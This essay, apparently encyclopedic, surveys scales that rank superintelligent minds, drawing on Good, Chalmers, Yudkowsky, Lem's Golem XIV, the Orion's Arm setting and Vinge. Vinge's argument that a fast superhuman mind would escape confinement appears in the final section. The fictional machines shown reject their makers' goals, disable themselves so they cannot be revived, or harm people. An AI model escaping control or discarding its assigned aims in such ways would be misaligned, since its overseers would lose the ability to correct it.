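# Ranking superintelligences: scales that sort minds beyond the human level into tiers

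## What it means to rank superintelligent minds

Scales of superintelligence sort minds more able than any human into ordered tiers. Novelists, philosophers, forecasters and AI companies have proposed them for quite different purposes. Some scales rank machines by how much they can accomplish, and others by how they think. Several of their creators add that each tier would be more alien to humans than the last. Two of the scales come from fiction and are not evidence.

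Much of this thinking goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage as the basic argument of the whole field, but leaves out Good's proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the proviso in full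 in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Good's term "ultraintelligent" covers every machine above a single threshold. By his argument, there would soon be many such machines, each better than its designer, and the term would apply equally to the first and the thousandth. His definition also compares machines with individual people, but a machine could far surpass each living physicist individually and still achieve less than the world's physicists do together. Good knew that counting minds is awkward, because he expected machines to exchange information so freely that "it would be a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several" (Good, 1962, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*).

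Real machines are less even in their abilities than the phrase "all the intellectual activities" suggests. Good credited machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people with imagination (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Researchers now call this unevenness a jagged profile. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the example of models like ChatGPT, which excel at reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge but do poorly on speed and on storing long-term memories.

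Later writers use two terms where Good used one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI far more capable than humans in virtually all domains. Authors disagree about which humans to use for the comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets AGI at the level of the median person and ASI above large groups of experts. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) sets the bar for superintelligence at the best individual human brain, so a machine that beats every individual but no large organisation would count as superintelligent by that standard but not by the DeepMind report's. The 2025 paper also criticises writers for using "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. To separate the terms, it places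 ultraintelligence above superintelligence and requires that an ultraintelligent machine can improve its own architecture, an ability Good had inferred from his definition rather than included in it.

### Orderings, distances and thresholds

Karate belts give only an ordering. A brown belt ranks above a green belt, but getting from green to brown may take much more or much less work than getting from brown to black.

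Chess ratings give distances as well. Under the usual Elo system, a player 200 points stronger than an opponent should take about 76 per cent of the points between them, and a player 400 points stronger about 91 per cent, whether the two are club players or professionals. If Anna stands 400 points above Ben and Ben 200 above Carla, then Anna is twice as far above Ben as Ben is above Carla, and the statement has consequences that anyone can check by having them play. (Even so, nobody with a rating of 2400 is "twice as good" as somebody with 1200, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.)

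Numbered tiers often rank minds without measuring how far apart they are, although the numbers look like measurements. Suppose three minds score 1, 2 and 4 on some test, so the upper gap is twice the lower one. Squaring the scores keeps the order but gives 1, 4 and 16, and the upper gap is now four times the lower. Taking logarithms to base 2 instead gives 0, 1 and 2, with equal gaps. Unless there is a reason to prefer one of these versions, the scores establish only the order. Anyone who claims that a level-five mind is as far above a level-four mind as that one is above a level-three mind therefore needs to specify a unit for measuring the gaps.

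A threshold is a line where something changes in kind. A child who has not learned how the pieces move cannot play chess, so no chess rating applies, not even a very low one. The grandmaster title, by contrast, requires a rating of 2500, among other things, but a person's chess does not change in kind between 2499 and 2500. That line is a convention the chess federation uses for convenience. Scales of superintelligence contain both sorts of line, and it is often unclear from the labels which sort a given line is.

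If one system is better at proving theorems and another at persuading people, ranking them requires deciding how much each task counts. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument depends on there being such a thing as intelligence and on our being able to compare it between systems. He adopts both as simplifying assumptions and grants that someone might deny either. He also stipulates that speed is a separate matter, so a machine that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, counts a mind that is only faster as one of three forms of superintelligence, so speeding up a machine could raise its rank on his scale but not on Chalmers's.

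The distinction between order and distance matters for takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call a takeoff fast or slow depending on how long it takes. An ordering is enough to record when a machine reaches each tier, but judging whether progress sped up from one pair of tiers to the next also requires knowing how far apart the tiers in each pair are. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems that design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. A takeoff could also happen without this process, for example if human researchers steadily built larger machines.

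Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. In the version he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are machines, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within that period if physics allowed it, though Chalmers accepts that it does not. Either explosion could occur without the other. In a pure speed explosion, the machines would think the same kinds of thoughts as at the start, only much faster.

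### Capability and foreignness

That last case shows why it helps to distinguish capability, which is what a mind can do, from foreignness, which is how much its concepts, aims and ways of reasoning differ from human ones.

A faithful simulation of one engineer's brain, running a thousand times faster than the original, would finish forty years of work in about two weeks. Yet it would have her habits of thought and her sense of what matters, and a colleague who read its notes would recognise them. An octopus is far less able than the simulated engineer, but far stranger. It can unscrew a jar to get at the food inside, but in experiments it is often a slow learner, and most of its neurons are in its arms.

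*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against a linear model of intelligence, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. If AI is strange rather than simply higher or lower, the paper argues, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to people. Such a failure would not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor would a brilliant IQ score show broad ability beyond that kind of test. Both inferences are fairly safe for humans because human abilities tend to occur in familiar combinations, but they are unreliable for a mind with a different combination of abilities.

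A machine's mind might be foreign to people for reasons other than greater ability. Genewein and colleagues report one such reason, from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. He argues that because people can take in and give out very little information compared with what their brains process, they have to build compact models of the world and of one another, made of broad abstractions. A machine with much wider channels may never need such abstractions, and may form finer ones or none at all. On this account, it would be foreign at any level of ability. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data does seem to produce systems that can reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay raises the related possibility that human scientists might keep an advantage over a first-rate machine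 on some very hard problems, because they draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

More capable minds may also be more foreign to us, since a mind that solves problems nobody else has solved probably has some concepts that nobody else has. But this claim needs its own argument, because a scale built only on performance provides no evidence for or against it.

### The argument from animals

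Most people who find tiers above human intelligence plausible do so because there seem to be tiers below it. Intelligence seems to increase from a mouse to a dog to a chimpanzee to a human, and it would be odd if the increase stopped exactly at us.

I. J. Good described an early scale of this kind in 1962, which measured the distance between levels of intelligence by the cost of getting from one to the next. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and creatures had human form for only the last million. One could probably get from the lizard to the baby "at many times the expense". A further small percentage increase in cost would then produce "the baby Newton and better".

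The best-known picture comes from Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*, which contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The other places mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein close together towards the left and continues to the right, where it is still empty. Scott Alexander summarised the reasoning in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017): measured by evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure or performance on various tasks, the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. Forecasters who think the two gaps are similar will expect AI to take a long time to cross the human range, but it might cross it quickly.

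How well this works depends on the measure. The human range is surely narrow in brain anatomy, but it is enormous in chess, where well over a thousand rating points separate a casual player from a world champion, and mice and chimpanzees have no rating at all. Even with a single measure, the spacing depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. Common estimates give a mouse brain about 70 million neurons, a chimpanzee's 28 billion and a human's 86 billion. The difference between chimpanzee and human is about twice the difference between mouse and chimpanzee, yet a chimpanzee has 400 times as many neurons as a mouse, while a human has only about three times as many as a chimpanzee. Neither calculation makes Einstein stand out from his neighbours, so Yudkowsky's narrower point holds, but whoever draws the row chooses how to space the rest of it.

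The blog post *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes a passage in which the writer Tim Urban turns Yudkowsky's line into a staircase. Urban writes that just as a chimpanzee can never grasp that skyscrapers can be built, people could never comprehend what a machine two steps above them can do, even if it tried to explain. To a machine near the top, we would be like ants. Urban's steps are equal, but he gives no unit for measuring them. He also goes well beyond Yudkowsky's line by shifting from how much a mind can do to whether anyone below could understand it.

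That argument assumes that the relation between chimpanzees and humans would recur above the human level, and there is reason to doubt this. Chimpanzees cannot follow any explanation of a skyscraper because they lack human language. Humans have language, writing and mathematics, and routinely follow proofs they could never have found. Perhaps language was a threshold that minds cross only once, after which a patient enough learner can in principle understand anything. Or there may be further thresholds that we cannot see from below, just as chimpanzees cannot see the one that separates them from us. Comparing humans with animals does not settle the question, because it provides only one example of such a crossing, which we see from the upper side.

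The analogy has two other weaknesses. Animals do not fall into a single ranking. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, finds thousands of seeds that it buried months earlier, which few humans could match, but nobody ranks it above us. A ranking of existing animals also cannot show how far the scale extends beyond them. Good considered a ceiling, suggesting that a brain, real or artificial, with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, much as firms and countries can grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that machines face no such ceiling. This was a guess, as was his date of 1978 for these developments.

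### Three questions for any scale

Ranking superintelligent minds requires choosing what to measure. I. J. Good chose performance in intellectual activities. Other candidates are speed, resources, the design of a mind, and its effects on the world. A machine that ranks high on one of these measures may rank low on another.

I. J. Good drew the line for ultraintelligence at the cleverest individual human because he expected a machine that crossed it to set off an intelligence explosion. Such a machine would be better than any person at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. That prediction is disputable. If designing better machines takes a whole research community, a machine could surpass every individual without much changing.

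Minds on different tiers may also influence one another. Those on a lower tier may be able to build, teach or correct those above, or give them aims, and may receive help, explanations or orders in return. Good relied on influence in both directions. People would educate the machine and teach it about its own construction, and it would then tell them how to keep it under control. That last step requires the machine to be willing to tell them, which is all that his word "docile" covers, but it also requires people to be able to understand what the machine tells them and check that it is true.

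## Lem's Golem XIV and Orion's Arm: levels divided by barriers

Good expected machines to go on designing better machines without a break. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem invented a supercomputer, Golem XIV, that explains why progress might come in steps instead. The American military built it to plan wars, but it took up philosophy. Most of the story consists of its lectures to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, framed by the recollections of fictional staff members. Lem published the first part in Polish in 1973. Lecture XLIII, in which Golem describes its own mind and the minds above it, followed in August 1981, according to Tell Tale Books' catalogue entry *Lecture XLIII*.

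Orion's Arm is a shared science-fiction setting that volunteers write online as an encyclopaedia from the far future. Its scale of minds runs from S0, for humans and their equals, to S6, for minds that fill whole groups of stars. Golem XIV and Orion's Arm contain the fullest statements of the idea that each tier of mind is more foreign than the last. Both are fiction, and they are useful because their writers thought through what would follow if such tiers existed.

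Lem did not share all of Golem's opinions. In a 1972 letter to his translator Michael Kandel, printed on his official site, Lem.pl, he wrote that speaking through a computer let him say things he would not otherwise dare to. In Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, he says he shares many of Golem's views on the accidental origin of humans, but not its view that human emotions are redundant.

### Golem's zones of silence

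Golem puts the human brain at zero on its scale and gives animals negative values. It asks its audience to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon. The brain's IQ climbs to 200, 300, then 400, and at some point the brain stops working because it has entered what Golem calls a "zone of silence". If the brain gets through, it comes out far more capable, and its intelligence rises again until it reaches the next zone.

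Inside a zone, a brain has outgrown its old way of working but does not yet have the structure for a new one. Lem's zones resemble the ceiling that Good considered for overgrown brains, except that a brain can get past them.

Evolution cannot cross these zones, Golem argues, because it works by small changes and every generation has to survive. An animal whose brain has seized up will not live long enough to have descendants with a better one. Human brains therefore stopped growing just below the first zone, at the limit of what protein networks can do. Golem got through by dividing itself in two, so that one part could rebuild the other.

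This part of the argument is sound. A mechanic can stop an engine, take it apart and put it back together differently, but a species has to stay alive while it evolves. The barrier that stopped evolution therefore need not stop a designer, and Golem needs a further reason why a mind that can rebuild itself would find the next step hard.

Another reason, according to Golem, is that a mind can describe itself only as well as its level allows. The tasks that would guide its growth can be solved "only from the top down", by a mind that already has the richer means they require. Golem compares the next level to a club whose membership fee is always more than the candidate has. It also cites the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Golem likens higher minds to islands of mathematical truth that nobody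 can reach step by step from the mainland.

Both comparisons are weak. A statement that one formal system cannot prove may be easy to prove in a second system with one extra axiom, so Gödel's theorem does not show that the next step up must be large. A maker also does not always need richer means than the thing it makes. Programmers who play mediocre chess have written programs that beat world champions, and evolution produced people without understanding anything. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes passages from the non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae* (1964), where Lem himself argues that people could construct a thinking machine as a "black box", without knowing how it works inside, since human brains arose that way.

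Golem's rule makes better sense as a claim about planning: a mind can cross a zone, but it cannot know beforehand that the crossing will succeed. Golem supports this reading when it adds that such a task is free of risk only for those who follow someone who took the full risk.

### What a crossing can cost

A mind entering a zone cannot tell whether it is in a tunnel or a trap. According to Golem, nobody can construct a theory that predicts the outcome for every kind of brain. Golem set up a rescue program to revive itself if the crossing failed. Golem later concluded that the program could not have worked, because the changes are partly irreversible, and that it had been lucky.

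The first zone has two ways through, and the engineers had unknowingly set Golem XIII, Golem XIV's predecessor, on the harder one. It went deep into the zone and for a time rose higher than Golem XIV, then got stuck and disintegrated. The staff had no idea what was happening and attributed its odd behaviour to a "schizophrenic defect".

A crossing may succeed and still be a mistake, because each zone has several exits and some lead to forms of mind that can never rise further. Golem's example is the insects, which committed early to an external skeleton. There are now more species of insect than of all other animals combined, but none of them will grow a large brain. A mind that has crossed two or three zones may have made a similar commitment without noticing, and it cannot tell from its past success whether it has.

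Lem's drama leaves out the fact that software can be copied. A mind could send a hundred copies into the zone by different routes and stay behind itself. Most might fail, but the mind would lose only computing time, whereas Golem risked its existence. The original would still have to tell which returning copies had become wiser and which had merely become strange.

### Foreign by origin and foreign by rank

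Golem gives two reasons why it is alien to people. Early in the lecture, it says the first difference lies in "the manner of our origin", not in size or intellectual power. Human intelligence developed to serve a body that had to stay alive, and evolution controls it through pleasure, pain, love and fear. Golem has no such history, so it would be alien even if it were no cleverer than its audience.

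The second account introduces rank. Golem explains that it would have to degrade itself intellectually to become a person. People who are deep in thought forget themselves and attend only to the problem, and Golem asks its listeners to imagine that state greatly magnified. It concludes that the more intelligent a mind is, the less of a person it is. The kindness and irony in its lectures are a mask it wears out of politeness to its hosts.

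The second account is weaker. Absorbed thinkers forget themselves for an hour but keep their personalities, and the greatest mathematicians have not noticeably lacked personality. While writing the lecture, Lem reached a more modest conclusion, that a brain can exist without a personality. That makes impersonal minds possible at any level, but not more likely at higher levels.

Golem's view of genius is close to the picture Yudkowsky later drew, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Golem says it would be better to be an ordinary human than a chimpanzee of genius. The difference in brain structure between an average person and a genius is slight, since genius comes from a lucky combination of ordinary genes and is lost when that person dies. A Golem of genius could not exist, because it would already belong to the next species up.

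Golem also answers the suggestion that language lets a patient enough human understand anything. It grants that people may learn without limit, "but only in a human way". It pictures each kind of mind as living between two parallel barriers, free to travel along them forever. A higher mind can communicate across a barrier by using the lower mind's picture of the world. People who talk to chimpanzees in sign language can present themselves as keepers, runners or jugglers, but not as priests or astrophysicists. Similarly, Golem can tell its audience only about the parts of itself that have some human counterpart.

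This claim is consistent but hard to test. If people understand an explanation from Golem, Golem can reply that it had already translated the matter into human terms, and if they don't, their failure confirms the barrier. A test would need an independent way to tell what the translation lost, such as a task that Golem can do but people still can't after hearing the explanation. Researchers have begun using the chess program AlphaZero to study how much people can learn from a stronger player.

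### Golem's pause and Honest Annie's silence

Golem could already have gone higher. It can talk to people, and they can understand it a little, only because it has stopped one step above them. It stopped mainly because several routes lead upwards and taking one would mean giving up the others for good, and it is still making up its mind. It also feels some obligation to its audience.

*To Hear the Other*, an essay on Lem, notes that Golem deliberately adapts its speech to humans, but the lecture halls slowly empty and Golem realizes that it cannot make its thoughts comprehensible. In Lem's story, therefore, the willingness to explain that Good hoped for in a "docile" machine is not enough to make the machine understood.

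Honest Annie, a second machine, has gone one zone further than Golem. She no longer needs outside electricity because she can release nuclear energy by thinking. Golem, who calls her its cousin, finds her about as hard to talk to as people find Golem, and admits that it learns no more from her statements than from its own guesses. Golem assures its anxious audience that she could interfere in human affairs on a large scale but does not. People, being at a lower level, cannot tell whether the reason is restraint, indifference or preoccupation.

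In the afterword, both machines permanently stop communicating with the world. At 2:10 one morning, Golem draws 90 per cent of its permitted power for nine minutes, Honest Annie uses 40 per cent more than usual, and then consumption in both buildings falls to zero. A month later, investigators find a worn contact and faint traces of radioactivity, and most experts decide that the machines caused the damage deliberately to prevent anyone from reviving them. The narrator does not believe that Golem killed itself, but he cannot say whether the machines rose to a higher level or met with disaster on the way.

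The last pages leave human observers with a dead machine and a few readings on an electricity meter. They cannot tell whether its mind ascended to a godlike level or died in an accident, because both would leave the same evidence. Annie's silence alone could equally be the result of a breakdown like Golem XIII's, though readers have often been tempted to take it as a sign that she is wiser than Golem.

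### The levels of Orion's Arm

Orion's Arm assigns numbers to such levels. M. Alan Kazlev wrote its main page on them, *Singularity Levels*, dated 31 December 2001, and he and two colleagues have revised it since. The setting uses "singularity" for the passage to a new kind of mind. Minds at each level can achieve some things that minds below could not imagine, and each level needs more machinery than the one below.

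| Level | Invented abilities | Invented hardware |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Flexible problem-solving, language and partial self-awareness, as in humans | A brain, or a small processor |
| S1 | Thinks thousands of times faster and solves problems that no enhanced human can | A processor that fits in a human-sized body |
| S2 | Stands to S1 as S1 stands to S0 | A cyborg body of a kind that S0 engineers cannot build |
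| S3 | Makes crude wormholes, which are short cuts through space | A computer the size of a moon, or several the size of asteroids |
| S4 | Makes engines that need no propellant, and better wormholes | Several computers the size of moons or of Jupiter |
| S5 | Creates artificial universes that nobody can enter | Several Jupiter-sized computers, some with others built around stars |
| S6 | Creates artificial universes that others can enter | Thousands of such computers, spread over many stars |

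Animals and simple machines come below S0. Levels from S7 upwards are hypothetical even within the fiction.

Orion's Arm covers S1 minds in the most detail. Its *First Toposophic* page describes a typical S1 processor made of diamond-like material as a cube about 25 centimetres on a side. The cube weighs 55 kilograms, performs 1.56 × 10²² operations a second and could support 15,600 human-level minds if divided up. The last figure seems to come from the choice of a convenient cube size, since the same page allots one cubic centimetre to a human-level mind and a 25-centimetre cube has a volume of 15,625 cubic centimetres.

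Orion's Arm says it would be meaningless to call an S1 mind 15,000 times as intelligent as a human, because no number of humans, however well they cooperated, could match its best work. An S1 mind does the work of about 15,000 people on simple jobs, but the ratio rises on harder jobs and has no finite value on a job that no number of humans could do. This is a good reason to distrust any single multiplier.

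Other contributors did not heed the warning. According to Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Mindmaps*, first published in 2013, an average S1 mind is about 15,600 times as capable as an average human-level one, and an average S2 mind about 5.1 billion times. The second step is roughly 330,000-fold; if it were also 15,600-fold, S2 would be only 243 million times the human level. This conflicts with the statement that S2 stands to S1 as S1 stands to S0, at least if that statement is about amounts. Kazlev's page describes the scale as "super-exponential/logarithmic", which does not settle the matter, because each step on a logarithmic scale multiplies by the same factor, while on a super-exponential scale the factor itself grows.

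The scale also has fractional levels such as 1.1 and 1.2. These can fit on a scale of leaps because a mind can improve gradually within a level and still need a leap to leave it, just as water can warm from 10 to 90°C and stay liquid. The fractions would be harder to defend if anyone used them to measure distance across a barrier, for instance by treating 1.9 as nearly 2.

### New forms of thought

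In Orion's Arm, "toposophy" is the science of such changes in a mind. Its main finding is that ordinary enhancement eventually stops producing better thinking, even though a person or machine can keep adding memory, skills and processors, and each addition makes the next easier. Working memory equal to that of 15,000 people would not lift anyone to S1. Neither would speed, just as an insect that thought a thousand times faster would still not understand advanced mathematics.

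The insect example is persuasive and fits Chalmers's stipulation that speed is separate from intelligence, but it shows only that some minds lack the structure for mathematics. Humans have that structure, and a human with a million years and unlimited paper might get a very long way. The dispute is over whether anything is out of reach of human thought in the way that mathematics is out of reach of an insect's.

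The writers try to fill the gap by naming four powers that appear at S1. Foresight is the ability to find exactly which variables to adjust in a complicated system to get a desired result. Oversight is the ability to detect patterns in apparently unrelated events. Ideogenesis is a constant flow of creative leaps without visible steps between them. Translogic is whatever such minds use in place of logic, and human-level observers suspect that it relates to logic as quantum mechanics relates to Newtonian mechanics. The first three are much better versions of things people already do. Only translogic would be a new form of thought, but nobody in the setting below S1 can say what it is, and the writers could hardly explain it themselves, since they are human.

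The word "toposophic" almost certainly came from Lem. An entry in the fictional encyclopaedia credits the name "Toposophic Barriers" to his description in *Golem XIV*. Although the credit is part of an invented history, it names a real author and book, so whoever wrote it knew the source. Golem speaks of "toposophy" and "interzonal barriers". In both works, minds stop growing at certain points, can get past them only by being rebuilt, and follow paths that branch irreversibly. The encyclopaedia traces the word "singularity" to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge instead.

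Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Scales* lists several rivals to the S-scale, which fictional inventors developed over thousands of years. Some renumber the same levels. On the Ken Ferjik linear scale, S1 becomes "So:2" and every other level moves up by one. On another scale, S1 is "TU3" because the two levels below it are reserved for ordinary and exceptionally bright minds. The Forad scale groups S1 with S2, S3 with S4, and, at the top, S5 with S6. If a real barrier separates S1 from S2, the Forad scale leaves out what the S-scale is meant to mark. Yet both scales remain in use, which suggests that the setting's inhabitants decide where to divide levels at least partly for convenience.

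Toposophers in the setting do not know whether every way past a barrier leads to the same kind of mind, or whether minds that diverge can later reach a common higher level. If two S2 minds have nothing in common except that each has moved beyond S1, their shared label may be more misleading than informative. The encyclopaedia acknowledges that an accurate map of possible minds would need thousands of axes, and treats the six levels as a simplification for the general public.

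### Ascension and the loss of goals

An S1 mind in this setting cannot simply upgrade itself to S2, because its basic structure has reached its limit. Somebody has to construct an S2 mind that is based on it and contains its memories, a process called ascension. Little of the earlier character may survive, and goals that once mattered most may become unstable or irrelevant, so some inhabitants regard the result as a reincarnation. In another entry, "transcension" means the emergence of a separate being that has an excellent model of its predecessor but is not the same individual.

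Most minds that care about remaining themselves are therefore wary of ascending. Some use special modifications to preserve their goals. GAIA, Earth's planetary defence system and the setting's most notorious ascender, reached S2 with its purpose intact without such modifications. It then drove most people off the planet, causing great suffering. The encyclopaedia says that keeping its purpose was perhaps lucky for GAIA but unlucky for everyone else on Earth.

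Whether a change of goals is dangerous or welcome thus depends on the original goals. Ascension might destroy good aims that people had given a machine, but if the aims were narrow, keeping them would be worse. Lem's military engineers faced the loss of aims that were good from their own point of view. In the foreword that Brown quotes, they try to instil in their machines the national interest and obedience to the President, but Golem XIV announces that American military supremacy does not interest it at all.

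Neither work explains why crossing a barrier should unsettle a mind's goals. One plausible reason is that goals depend on concepts. A mind that aims to protect "the nation" may find, once it understands politics better, that the word refers to nothing definite, and must then decide what it had been protecting. But a mind could also outgrow a concept gradually, without crossing a barrier, as people sometimes do between childhood and middle age. And a goal that refers to something simple, such as the number of electrons in a box, might stay the same however much the mind is rebuilt.

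### How anyone could know the levels exist

In Orion's Arm, no mind can know the exact level of a mind above it. Higher minds usually do not reveal their level when asked, and lesser beings have to take much of what they believe about higher minds on faith. Even other high-ranking minds cannot meaningfully validate measurements of a mind's level.

The rule undermines the scale if applied strictly. If nobody at S0 can verify any rank above S0, human-level scholars have no grounds for distinguishing S4 from S5. They may know that minds beyond them exist, but anything more is hearsay from beings fully able to deceive them. When minds of different levels come into conflict, the higher nearly always wins, and according to Orion's Arm, the loser may still believe that it won.

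The history of GAIA illustrates the rule. For a long time, the other inhabitants of the solar system disagreed over whether GAIA had ascended a second time. Many thought GAIA was only the strongest of the S1 minds. Higher beings settled the question much later by examining the traces, and scholars at S0 learned the answer from those beings.

In Orion's Arm, the solution is that observers can see a mind's hardware and some of its achievements. Hardware is the less reliable guide, because the theory of barriers implies that size alone does not raise a mind's level. An astronomer can see that a computer is as big as Jupiter, but it might be one S4 mind, an enormous S1 mind that stopped improving long ago, or a library. Alexey Turchin's scale would avoid this difficulty because it defines levels by the resources a superintelligence commands.

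Achievements work better because observers can check them without understanding how they were done. If a mind makes a wormhole, for example, observers can send a ship through it. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can tell which of two grandmasters is stronger by counting their wins. Many problems are also far easier to check than to solve. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, but they may be unable to find the two numbers from their product. A lower mind can therefore verify that a higher one exceeds it, and can sometimes rank several higher ones against each other.

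Such tests establish only a mind's minimum ability, because a mind can always do less than its best. They can also credit the wrong mind. In Orion's Arm, an S1 being sometimes runs on plasma processors, which only S4 minds or higher can make, so its feats may owe something to the mind that supplied the processors. Counting wins is impossible when success is hard for lesser minds to judge, as with advice on how to govern a civilisation for the next thousand years.

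A win also doesn't establish a difference in kind. Observers would need a pattern across many minds for that. Suppose they studied ten thousand machines and found that performance fell into a few separate clusters. If extra hardware never moved a machine from one cluster to the next, but a particular rebuild often did, they would have good evidence of barriers, even if they understood none of the thoughts of the machines beyond them. Chemists knew that elements came in families decades before anyone understood why. So minds at a lower level could learn that higher levels exist, even if they could never be certain of any single mind's rank, and the strict version of the rule is too strong.

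The last steps of the scale are numbered like the first but rest on less evidence, because there are too few cases at the top for clusters to show. *Maximum Toposophic Level* (Boese, 2011) collects the setting's theories about why nobody has found an S7 mind: further growth may be impossible, the S6 minds may have taken a dead-end path, or S7 minds may always go mad and destroy everything around them. In 2024 another contributor added that S7 minds might be undetectable because they could keep their computing in universes of their own. The same contributor added that two S6 minds may differ so much that putting them at one level is of little use.

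### What barriers would mean for takeoff

A takeoff with barriers would alternate between fast growth and standstill. In Orion's Arm, a mind that has just ascended usually improves itself quickly until it reaches the limit of its new structure, where it then spends most of its time. The next ascension brings a sudden jump.

Suppose, for example, that a machine starts with a score of 20, on a design that can never exceed 100, and that each round of redesign closes half of the remaining gap. Its scores run 60, 80, 90, 95 and so on, and by the tenth round it gains less than a tenth of a point. If a rebuild then raises the limit to 10,000, the next round takes the machine to about 5,050. Extrapolating from the five rounds before the rebuild would have given a score of about 100 indefinitely.

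Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires each machine to be able to design a better one. If barriers divide the levels, machines can do this within a level but not at its upper edge, so there would be several short explosions with pauses between them. If the first barrier lies just above the best human, machines might stall while people could still follow and correct them. If it lies far above, machines would overtake humanity long before anything slowed them down. In Orion's Arm, an S1 mind can dismantle stars without having crossed the second barrier.

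Pauses would help people only if they recognised them as pauses. A long period in which larger computers brought little improvement would look like the end of progress, and might persuade governments to relax. The fictional chronology of Orion's Arm illustrates this. Its first S1 mind appeared in secret by the year 351 of the setting's calendar. Scholars designed a machine with a slightly higher limit in 1593, and S2 minds emerged in numbers only 25 years later. The public record therefore showed more than twelve centuries of standstill before a sudden jump. GAIA had made the same jump long before, but most observers had failed to notice.

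Barriers could also slow a takeoff by making machines reluctant to ascend. If ascending endangers a mind's goals, a mind that wants those goals fulfilled has a reason to stay where it is, as many inhabitants of Orion's Arm do. Unfortunately, the minds that did reach the next level would be those indifferent to losing their goals, like Lem's Golem with its pure curiosity, or those as fixed on their purpose as GAIA. Anyone forecasting the character of the strongest machines would have to allow for that selection.

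No observation so far requires us to believe in such barriers, and an ordinary slowdown is easy to mistake for one. A machine that scores 98 per cent on a test has little room to improve its score, even if its abilities are still growing. A shortage of data or electricity can also slow progress. If a mind reached a barrier in Lem's sense, its progress would stop across many unrelated tasks at about the same time. Extra resources would not restore it, but a change in the mind's design would.

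## Vinge and Bostrom: faster minds and better minds

In the fictional world of Orion's Arm, no amount of extra speed can lift a human mind to the next level. Vernor Vinge had already made a similar claim outside fiction. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would require some improvement beyond extra speed.

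Weak superhumanity can still be dangerous. Vinge introduced the term while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asks readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spends three seconds asking a question, the prisoner has five weeks to plan the answer. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. This assumes there is a way out that a human-like mind could find. If so, the prisoner's speed makes them far more likely to find it before the masters do.

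Vinge admits that strong superhumanity is hard to describe precisely. He expects such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. In a 1996 piece attached to his later replies to critics, he imagines a worldwide network in which large minds form for a difficult task and then break up into "smaller souls". Anyone ranking such minds would first have to decide how many there were, the difficulty Good foresaw with machines that share information freely.

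### The fast dog

To show why speed is not enough, Vinge imagines a dog whose mind has been enormously speeded up. He asks whether it would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living", and clearly expects the answer no. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Running a mind faster brings its thoughts sooner but does not change which thoughts it can have.
2. Some human insights are beyond a dog's mind however long it runs.
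3. Some insights are likewise beyond a human mind however long it runs.
4. A human mind that only runs faster will therefore never reach them.

The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 3. The dog in step 2 is there to make step 3 plausible.

Almost everyone will accept step 2. Dogs have lived beside people in enormous numbers for well over ten thousand years, and none has learned algebra. Admittedly, each dog had a short life and started from almost nothing, because dogs pass on very little of what they learn. A single dog with a thousand years of memories might surprise us, but it probably still wouldn't learn algebra.

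Step 1 is less secure for people than for dogs, because people write things down and invent notations. Nobody could do calculus in the year 1000, but many teenagers can now, with brains that have hardly changed. A thousand years of human living therefore produced insights that no human had at the start, and a fast mind with a notebook could expect the same. Unlike a sped-up dog, it could also study how minds work and try to design a better one.

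The main disagreement is over step 3. Vinge supports it only by analogy with animals, and some philosophers and computer scientists hold that humans can in principle understand anything. Vinge may need only a weaker version, which is that some ideas might take a person longer to understand than the Sun will last, because they involve too many steps or too many things to hold in mind at once. Speed would help with these, but even thinking a thousand times faster might not make a noticeable difference.

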